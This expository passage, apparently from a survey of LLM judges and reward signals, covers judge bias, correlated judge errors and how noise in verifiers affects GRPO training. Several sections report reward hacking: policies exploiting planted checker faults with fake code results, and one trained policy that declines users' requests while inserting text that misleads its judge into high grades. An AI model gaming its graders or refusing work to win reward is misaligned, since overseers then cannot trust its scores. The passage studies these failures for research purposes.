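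*Cohen's kappa* is a measure of agreement that would have exposed this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A judge that always answers "faithful" would agree by chance on 102 of 105 responses, so $p_o$ equals $p_e$ and kappa is 0. Norman and colleagues recommend kappa for this reason, and note that the best judge on MT-Bench agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them. With two options, each preferred half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

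People also disagree with each other, and judges compare well with them in some settings. In the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed on about 81% of pairs without ties. On four of the six sets for which Rao and Callison-Burch had several human ratings, judges agreed with the combined human grade at least as well as individual raters agreed with one another.

### Problems the judge cannot solve

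Most of these comparisons concern taste or a stated criterion, but to grade a maths solution without a reference answer, a judge has to work out whether the solution is right. JudgeBench, a benchmark from when GPT-4o was a leading model, tests this with 350 pairs of answers to questions on maths, coding, reasoning and specialist knowledge. Only one answer in each pair is correct, so guessing scores 50%.

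Norman and colleagues measured scores of 66.7% for GPT-4o, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues measured 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier finding that judges do little better than chance on hard problems no longer holds for the best models on this benchmark.

A judge's accuracy also depends on its prompt and reasoning budget, so it may not carry over to another setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.4 by 96.4% to 81.2% in the first study but lost by 87.4% to 90.9% in the second, which allowed no written explanation and used low reasoning effort.

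The comparison between JEV and GPT-6 shows which verdicts require reasoning.

| Task for the judge | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the quality of chat responses | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| Check a short answer against supplied evidence | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Match a final answer to a reference | 94.0% | 96.7% |
| Find the correct solution to a logic puzzle | 68.4% | 95.9% |

JEV keeps up when the text contains everything needed to reach a verdict. Matching a reference answer is one of these easier tasks, which is why references help weak judges so much. Without a reference or evidence, even good models can fail. When asked whether each of 200 general responses contained invented facts, GPT-5.4 was right 56.0% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 96%. Some of its apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, since the labels come from the same collection as the faulty ones above.

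A model that is good at writing answers may not be good at judging them. *RankJudge* (2026) rates judges of long conversations on an Elo scale, as in chess. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,510, far below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,959. Claude used less than a third as many tokens per comparison, so it may have judged worse partly because it reasoned less.

Using the strongest judge for every comparison is expensive and may be unnecessary. Li and colleagues accepted the verdict of a cheaper judge, JEV, when its confidence was high and passed the other 31% of pairs to GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The combination worked less well when an elaborate style misled JEV, because JEV was then more often confident and wrong.

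### Answers from newer models

Developers often keep a judge for longer than the models it grades. This is a particular risk when the judge was trained on graded answers, because the models that wrote them will soon be out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct answer from pairs written by weak models, which solved 17% to 26% of the maths problems. They then tested the judges on pairs from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower across three judge models and three training methods.

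The judges may have lost accuracy partly because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Unfamiliarity also contributed, since retraining the judges on the stronger models' answers raised their accuracy on such answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The retrained judges could still grade the older answers reasonably well. All the judges were small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and the newest model whose answers they graded dated from early 2025. The size of the loss may be different for a current frontier model that judges from a prompt alone, but it will also need new tests when the answers it grades change.

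### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge that picks its own answer over another model's may be biased, or its answer may be better. Its win rate for its own answers therefore does not measure bias. In the medical study, Claude Opus 5 picked its own answers over 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin.

When a task has a known answer, an exact check can establish which model's answer was better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work by Chen and colleagues that took this approach. They found that stronger models favoured their own answers more, but in large part because those answers were better.

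A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one isn't necessarily biased toward its own work. It may have failed to solve the problem both when answering and when judging. A fairer test would also measure how often the judge accepts another model's wrong answer to the same question. Roytburg and colleagues, cited by Chae and colleagues, attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing quality.

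Most medical questions have no answer key, so Ansari and colleagues used other judges as the comparison. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the bias is the average rank from the seven outside judges minus the rank from the judge that wrote it:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} r_k - r_j$$

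Here $r_k$ is the rank that judge $k$ gives to model $j$'s answer, with 1 the best. If the outside judges put an answer fourth on average and its own judge puts it second, the bias is +2. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out.

Judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did, and all eight showed this bias. It ranged from +0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to +2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Qwen model's own answers won only 18.8% of their comparisons, so a win rate would not have shown its bias. The sizes are hard to compare between judges, because a judge whose answers already rank near the top can't move them up much. The other judges ranked Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average, so its bias of +0.97 was close to the maximum.

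This method measures how far a judge differs from the other judges, and the others could be wrong. A model that favors cautious medical advice will write cautious answers and rank them highly, and that caution may be justified. Reviews by physicians could settle whether it is, but they are not complete.

### Preference for a judge's family

Awuni and colleagues applied the same idea to families of models from one developer. Each judge compared answers from two families, and no judge saw its own answers. In the table, *support* is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting a tie as half a win.

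| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference | Own judge's extra support for its family over other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

(Awuni and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.)

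The last column is a misleading measure of bias because it also reflects the quality of the answers. It makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair only because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When different judges are compared on the same answers, the two have the same bias. The bias averaged 6.7 percentage points over the four families, and controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce it.

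### Where self-preference comes from

Not every study finds that judges favour themselves. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. The study used pairs of answers that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. It measured bias as how often a judge chose its own answer whichever answer was shown first, minus how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of such pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.229.

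These results depend on the two scoring models, whose scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If both overrate a model's answers, that model will seem to disfavour itself when it only disagrees with their scores. However, human experts agreed with how the pairs were sorted into equal and unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The study is good evidence that self-preference varies between models, but it is less certain whether any one model favours or disfavours itself.

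Judges seem to favor answers from their own model family partly because the writing is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found the text of each answer. Judges found text from their own family more predictable, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%, although this correlation can't prove that familiarity causes the effect. Chae and colleagues removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's selections without being told which model had made them. Seven judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that each put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. The remaining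 effect was 0.003 points on a 7-point scale.

A selection scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described it as the judge's own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. In the medical study, by contrast, showing model names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 to 1.15 ranks. A product name may be a weaker signal that the work is the judge's than the words "your own".

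Hiding which model wrote each answer is therefore not enough to prevent self-preference. Rubrics did not help in the medical study either, where the bias was 1.26 ranks without a rubric. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average among the more biased models by having them pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority. A judge from an unrelated model family avoids the direct conflict of interest, but it may still favour some models over others.

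### Errors that judges share

A panel of judges from different developers is one possible remedy for all these biases. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right far more often than any one of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people.

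The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel. A majority vote can correct a judge's mistake only if most of the other judges avoid it, and these judges were often wrong on the same items. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

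Kohli expresses this overlap as a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 divided by 4.13, or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above about 2.6. Choosing judges from different developers barely helped, because errors were almost as correlated between model families as within them. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

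When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these items were ambiguous, so a wrong verdict may only have disagreed with a narrow human majority. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. On a separate set of response pairs with clear labels, they were worth 1.99, and the panel scored 92.7% while its best member scored 95.5%. A panel can still be sensible when nobody knows which judge is best, because it usually beats the average member.

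Newer judges share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch compared JEV's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models repeated JEV's wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Larger models from the same developers did so at nearly the same rate. However, human raters had disagreed on most of these items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of an unclear criterion.

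Judges share fewer errors when one can solve a problem that another cannot. In the study by Li and colleagues, JEV gave 96 wrong verdicts with a confidence below 0.6, and GPT-6 was right on 63 of those items. A second judge is most useful when it can do reasoning that the first one missed. It adds much less when both judges favor the same kinds of answers or interpret a vague rubric in the same way.

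## Training a model on an exact check and on a judge's grade

Most of the experiments in this section use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt, so a wrong score for one answer also affects how the model learns from the others.

### A group of eight answers

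Once the check or judge has scored a prompt's answers, often eight of them, the training program calculates an *advantage* for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and an advantage further from zero has a larger effect.

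Suppose three of the eight answers are correct, and an exact check gives those a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625 divided by 0.484, or +1.29, and each incorrect answer gets −0.77. Flipping a single reward changes the mean and standard deviation, and therefore all eight advantages.

| Verdicts | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Incorrect, accepted | Incorrect, rejected |
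|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.29 | none | none | −0.77 |
| One false positive | +1.00 | none | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| One false negative | +1.73 | −0.58 | none | −0.58 |

Either mistake cuts the total advantage of the three correct answers by about a quarter, from 3.87 to 3.00 or 2.89. A false positive does more harm when correct answers are rare. If all eight answers are incorrect and the judge accepts one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and no correct answer offsets it. If the judge accepts all eight or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

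### Why random errors weaken the signal

Let $c$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct. If a judge's errors are random, a correct answer earns the judge's sensitivity $s$ on average, and an incorrect one earns the false positive rate $f$, which is one minus the specificity. The mean reward is therefore $cs + (1-c)f$. Subtracting it from each average reward gives

$$s - \bar{r} = (1-c)(s-f) = (1-c)J$$

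$$f - \bar{r} = -c(s-f) = -cJ$$

for correct and incorrect answers respectively. A perfect check would give $1-c$ and $-c$, so random errors multiply both by Youden's J.

Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this slightly, because errors change the standard deviation too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average gap between the advantages of correct and incorrect answers is $J/\sigma$. The judge in the first section's invented example had a $J$ of 0.70. If three in eight answers are correct, the gap is 1.40 with this judge and 2.07 with a perfect check, so 68% of the signal remains.

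Rad and colleagues then model how the share $p$ of incorrect answers changes over training:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every factor on the right except J is positive, so incorrect answers die out if J is positive, take over if it is negative, and show no trend if it is zero. Under this model, a noisy judge with a positive J therefore delays learning but does not lower the final accuracy, provided that the policy sometimes produces a correct answer at the start.

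Random false negatives can slow training considerably. Without them, the share of incorrect answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, so cutting the share to a quarter takes twice as many steps. The same reduction takes four times as many steps when there are random false negatives, because the share then falls in proportion to $1/t$.

### Experiments with random errors

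Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python and added random errors to its test results. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted. But because the training budget was limited, the errors also lowered the accuracy it reached. Gupta and Joshi report that with a J of 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of tasks if most errors were false negatives and 14.6% if most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without added errors.

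Some models tolerate far more noise than others. Lv and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a set of 500 competition problems after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Part of that loss may come from their training setup, which omitted a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring the limit raised the score of a noisy run by about 6 points.

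Results from random rewards seem to contradict the theory. These rewards have a J of zero, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same 500 problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. The update limit may have amplified useful habits the Qwen model already had, or the model may have seen the benchmark before. When given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them. A Qwen model's gain on an old maths benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the reward used to train it was any good.

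### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The derivation of J assumes that the policy cannot influence the error rates. Egashira and colleagues tested what happens when the policy can, using the decimal sums and planted faults described earlier. They trained each model for 500 steps and measured its true accuracy on 500 new problems.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3, 1.7B | OLMo3, 7B |
|---|---|---|
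| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to computer code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

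Random errors reduced performance by 1 to 14 points, while the fault involving the code-related word eliminated the skill entirely. Few outputs triggered that fault at the start, so J measured before training would have looked excellent, and this checker would have ranked above one that accepts half of all incorrect answers.

The two keywords had different effects because they encouraged different behaviour. Models rewarded for the polite word added it to answers that were otherwise mostly sound. Soon nearly every answer passed, so the advantages shrank to zero and learning stalled. Models rewarded for the other word wrote imitation code with made-up results, and training rewarded them for it.

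Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to outputs containing the trigger. They used 51 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. Phrases that tended to accompany correct answers usually led to a plateau. Phrases that tended to accompany incorrect answers were harmless if they were rare, but accuracy collapsed if they were common. For example, two phrases had conditional advantages of −0.14 and −0.13. One appeared in 5.9% of outputs before training, and its run ended at 89% accuracy. The other appeared in 12.8%, and its run ended at 2%.

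Removing some of a checker's errors can make the trained models worse. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models did worse, probably because the errors pushed all their answers in one direction. A fault also has to be reliable for models to learn to exploit it. When the code-related word earned a reward only half the time, the models ignored it and learned almost normally.

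False negatives were much less harmful, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

These faults were planted, and naturally occurring ones may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models trained with rewards for passing weak code tests and found that the share of rewarded programs that were incorrect did not grow. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2. A gap in one task's tests, like a wrong entry in an answer key, may not help a model on the next task.

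A model still learns mistakes from wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang, whom Gupta and Joshi also cite, replaced correct keys with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy across five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

### Training with the true score in view

Outside arithmetic, researchers rarely know the true quality of each output. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer task where true quality can be computed. In this task, access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, its target and the user's role. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features responsible for it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features were responsible. The true score rewards an explanation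 for naming those features and penalises it for naming others.

A model with 4 billion parameters was trained for 150 steps on the exact score, and further copies were then trained on seven kinds of degraded score. The exact program also scored every output from those copies, but these scores were not used to train them. Before training, the model's true score on new cases was 0.731.

| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Steps with no learning signal |
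|---|---|---|
| Exact score (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 | 11 and 24 |
| Exact score with one access rule missing (two runs) | 0.875 and 0.840 | 16 and 4 |
| Exact score that confuses similar features (two runs) | 0.844 and 0.806 | 9 and 12 |
| Model judge identifies the named features | 0.865 | 26 |
| 5% random errors in reading features | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% random errors in reading features (two runs) | 0.678 and 0.648 | 0 |
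| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.714 | 137 |
| Named features cover a full explanation | 0.692 | 75 |
| Named features are enough to fix the decision (two runs) | 0.667 and 0.639 | 68 and 51 |

(There was also a run with 30% random errors, which ended at 0.641.)

The reward in the last row depends on whether the named features would be enough to determine the decision, but it does not penalize naming irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three were responsible. At the end of the first of the two runs, the reward was 0.940, which by itself would have suggested that the training had worked, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

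Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. The model almost always stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group often received the same score, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. When one access rule was missing, the scores were much too low but still ranked explanations nearly correctly. GRPO compares answers within a group, so scores that are uniformly too low do little harm.

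The judge's grade produced a result of 0.865, about the same as the exact score's average of 0.871. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the judge's job was narrow. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, only identified which features an explanation named, and a program did the rest of the grading. The result therefore does not show that a judge can safely grade the reasoning itself.

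Arunkumar and colleagues could tell fairly well which rewards would do harm by testing them on prepared explanations. They measured the *selection error*, which is how often a reward prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. It was 0.504 for the decision-only reward, no better than a coin flip, and 0.208 for the one that encouraged padding. Across 13 runs, the loss in true score was roughly

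$$\text{loss} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where $s$ is here the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps with a learning signal. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for rewards that scored too generously and 0.77 for those that scored too harshly. When they repeated the work with different software and models, generous rewards again did more damage, but both slopes were much smaller. The padding reward cost 0.218 points in the original runs and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repeats. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

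### Answers that rules cannot compare

A rule-based check is a poor reward when correct answers come in many forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* introduces Principia, about 249,000 graduate-level problems whose answers are objects such as equations, sets and matrices. The rule-based checker math-verify can reject a correct answer to such a problem merely because two symbols are in a different order.

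Each training run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, and used either Principia or DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The reward came from math-verify, from a small model trained to verify answers, or from GPT-OSS-120B, a strong general model. All three compared the response with a reference answer.

| Source of the reward | DeepScaleR, average score | Principia, average score | Principia, AIME 2024 |
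|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.31 | 13.31 | 12.50 |
| math-verify | 28.67 | 16.30 | 5.52 |
| Small trained verifier | 29.93 | 9.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.45 | 31.80 | 22.71 |

The choice of verifier hardly mattered for simple numerical answers. For complex answers, only the strong judge produced a large gain, and the small verifier left the model worse than before training.

These results risk being circular because GPT-OSS-120B had also produced Principia's reference answers by majority vote. A different model, o3, graded the benchmark of complex answers, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. The AIME scores in the last column are stronger evidence because the answers are whole numbers, which are easy to check. Training with the judge nearly doubled the AIME score, while training with the other two rewards lowered it.

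The small verifier may have failed because of false positives. On 168 difficult comparisons labelled by people, the small verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 69 correct answers. But the published precision figures imply that the small verifier also accepted 14 incorrect ones, compared with 2 for GPT-OSS-120B.

One way to use less compute is to call a judge only when the rule rejects an answer. Huang and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which raised a policy's average score on six maths benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3, though training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where their rule rejects more than half of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

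### Judges that reason before grading

Without a reference answer, a judge has to rely on its own assessment of quality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that grade immediately with judges that reason first. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the standard and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 grades on general chat requests. The reasoning judges were also trained on its written reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the results.

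Policies trained on the non-reasoning judges soon earned almost perfect grades from those judges, but the policies' grades from GPT-OSS-120B rose for a while and then fell sharply. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Policies trained on the reasoning judges also kept earning higher grades from GPT-OSS-120B, and these grades rose fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs of the most successful policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, an old and fairly weak model. It now declined users' requests and added text that misled the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, about what a good response should be. More than 100 responses followed this pattern. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against it did not stop the judge from giving high grades.

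The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares responses, the policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the section with harder prompts, but another policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. Both policies were deliberately trained for a long time against a judge, and their scores are little evidence of how well the other models in the ranking write. But they show that a model can score near the top without giving useful responses.

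The judges' agreement with GPT-OSS-120B before training did not predict these results. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement, while a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave high grades only to policies trained on the reasoning judge. Reasoning judges that had not learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning led to the same decline as non-reasoning ones. This suggests that the successful judges had also copied GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses, although the experiment did not test that directly.

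### Rubric rewards

Liu and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics that GPT-OSS-120B had written for each request, dividing quality into specific criteria. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement to 89.7, but the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion wrongly or because the rubric omits something important. A stronger judge can apply the rubric more accurately but can't supply the missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, separated these problems in training on medical questions. When a weak judge marked the rubrics, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, other judges comparing responses without a rubric preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts.

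Better rubrics help. The survey reports that policies trained on rubrics written with access to a reference answer scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, while policies trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0. In another experiment in the survey, researchers planted eight biases in rubric judges. The policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and did not exploit the other two.

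### How accurate a judge has to be

Yan and colleagues, again cited by Gupta and Joshi, trained policies with judges of different accuracy. Training made the policy worse when the judge was right 81% of the time or less and improved it when the judge was right at least 92% of the time. Training would then start to help somewhere between those two accuracies.

That range is not a general threshold, because a judge's accuracy depends on which answers it has to grade, and training changes those answers. The small verifier in the Principia experiment agreed with people on 82.7% of the difficult comparisons. Training with it harmed the policy when answers were complex but more than doubled the policy's average score when answers were numerical.

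Raising a judge's accuracy can also make it easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter judge to recognise correct answers that the rule-based check had rejected. On such cases, its average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. When they used the improved judge as a reward, the policy found responses that the judge wrongly accepted. Around step 450, the reward began to diverge from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers. Even the best version of that policy scored 55.6, compared with 57.3 for the policy trained with the less accurate judge.

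### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Egashira and colleagues found that a trigger's initial frequency matters, and a judge's accuracy says nothing about that frequency. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined frequency with the judge's error rate in a single number. A pattern's *exposure* is the number of times per training step that the policy can expect to be rewarded for it:

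$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of responses that show the pattern before training, and FPR is the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and is accepted half the time has an exposure of 2.56. A pattern that is accepted 90% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of responses has an exposure of 0.23.

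Lyu and colleagues measured exposure for 14 known patterns of empty or misleading answers, then trained a small policy on maths problems with seven judges. The policy learned to exploit a judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. The policy did not learn to exploit any pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

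All 12 of these runs used hard problems, which the policy solved about 17% of the time before training. On easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time, it never learned to exploit a judge. This may be because an accepted exploit on a hard problem is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group, which gives it a larger advantage. That advantage was between 1.7 and 2.0 on hard problems, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Developers use judges partly for problems that are hard to check, and some of those will also be hard to solve.

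Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of the patterns to the policy's earlier training data to produce any exploitation, because the untouched policy showed one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. In most runs the examples made up about a quarter of that data. In six further runs they added only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data in total, and exposure again predicted which one would prevail in all six. But these results come from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and the method covers only patterns that someone has thought to list. The deceptive responses in Liu and colleagues' study emerged after hundreds of steps, and a list written beforehand might well have missed them.

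Testing a judge against patterns known to fool judges is still worthwhile, because newer models can be highly vulnerable to them. Qwen3.6 35B, from 2026, accepted one meaningless string as the correct answer to 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8 27B, from the same year, accepted each of the 14 test strings on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Limiting the damage during training

When one exploit is blocked, the policy may switch to another. Lyu and colleagues changed the reward to reject the pattern that had taken over in an earlier run, and a different pattern took over only 10 to 20 steps later than the original had.

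Training the judge to resist misleading strings works better, at least against the attacks in its training data. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, this training cut the average number of false positives in a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. A new search still found strings that the improved judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

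Occasional access to an exact check can also help. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was usually enough to restore progress where training had reached a plateau, but recovery from a collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behavior that the faulty checker had rewarded, but combined it with correct answers. This remedy requires an exact check, which may be too expensive to run that often.

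A training program can correct for random errors if their rates are known. Cai and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, used this correction to raise a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected certain formats. The same correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. Nobody has yet tested it on false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

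## Self-play when the rules decide the winner and when a judge does

In self-play, a model trains by competing against copies or earlier versions of itself and is rewarded for winning. In chess or poker, the rules decide who won, so the result is an exact check. In a debate, a model judge can decide the winner instead.

### The self-play loop

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, starting from random moves and knowing only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built it around a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a *value*, which is a prediction of the final result. Training repeats four steps:

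1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the network, and it favours the moves that the simulations explored most.
2. When the game ends, the program applies the rules and records +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
3. It updates the network to predict that result better and to give move probabilities closer to those of the search.
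4. The updated network plays the next games.

The third step reduces a quantity called the loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result and $v$ the predicted one, while $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ contains the move probabilities from the search and $\mathbf{p}$ those from the network. The last term keeps the network's parameters $\theta$ small. The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network would alone, which gives the network a stronger player to imitate.

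AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against an earlier DeepMind Go program.

These matches were necessary because the training reward cannot show progress. A player that always faces an equally strong opponent wins about as often as it loses, at any skill level.

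### Ability outside the game and against other opponents

The rules of chess determine the winner exactly, so the reward has no grading error. But skill at one game may not extend to another. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the three games, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

Even within one game, a self-trained player can fail against an opponent unlike itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest public Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting by getting it to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs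 could easily beat the same adversary.

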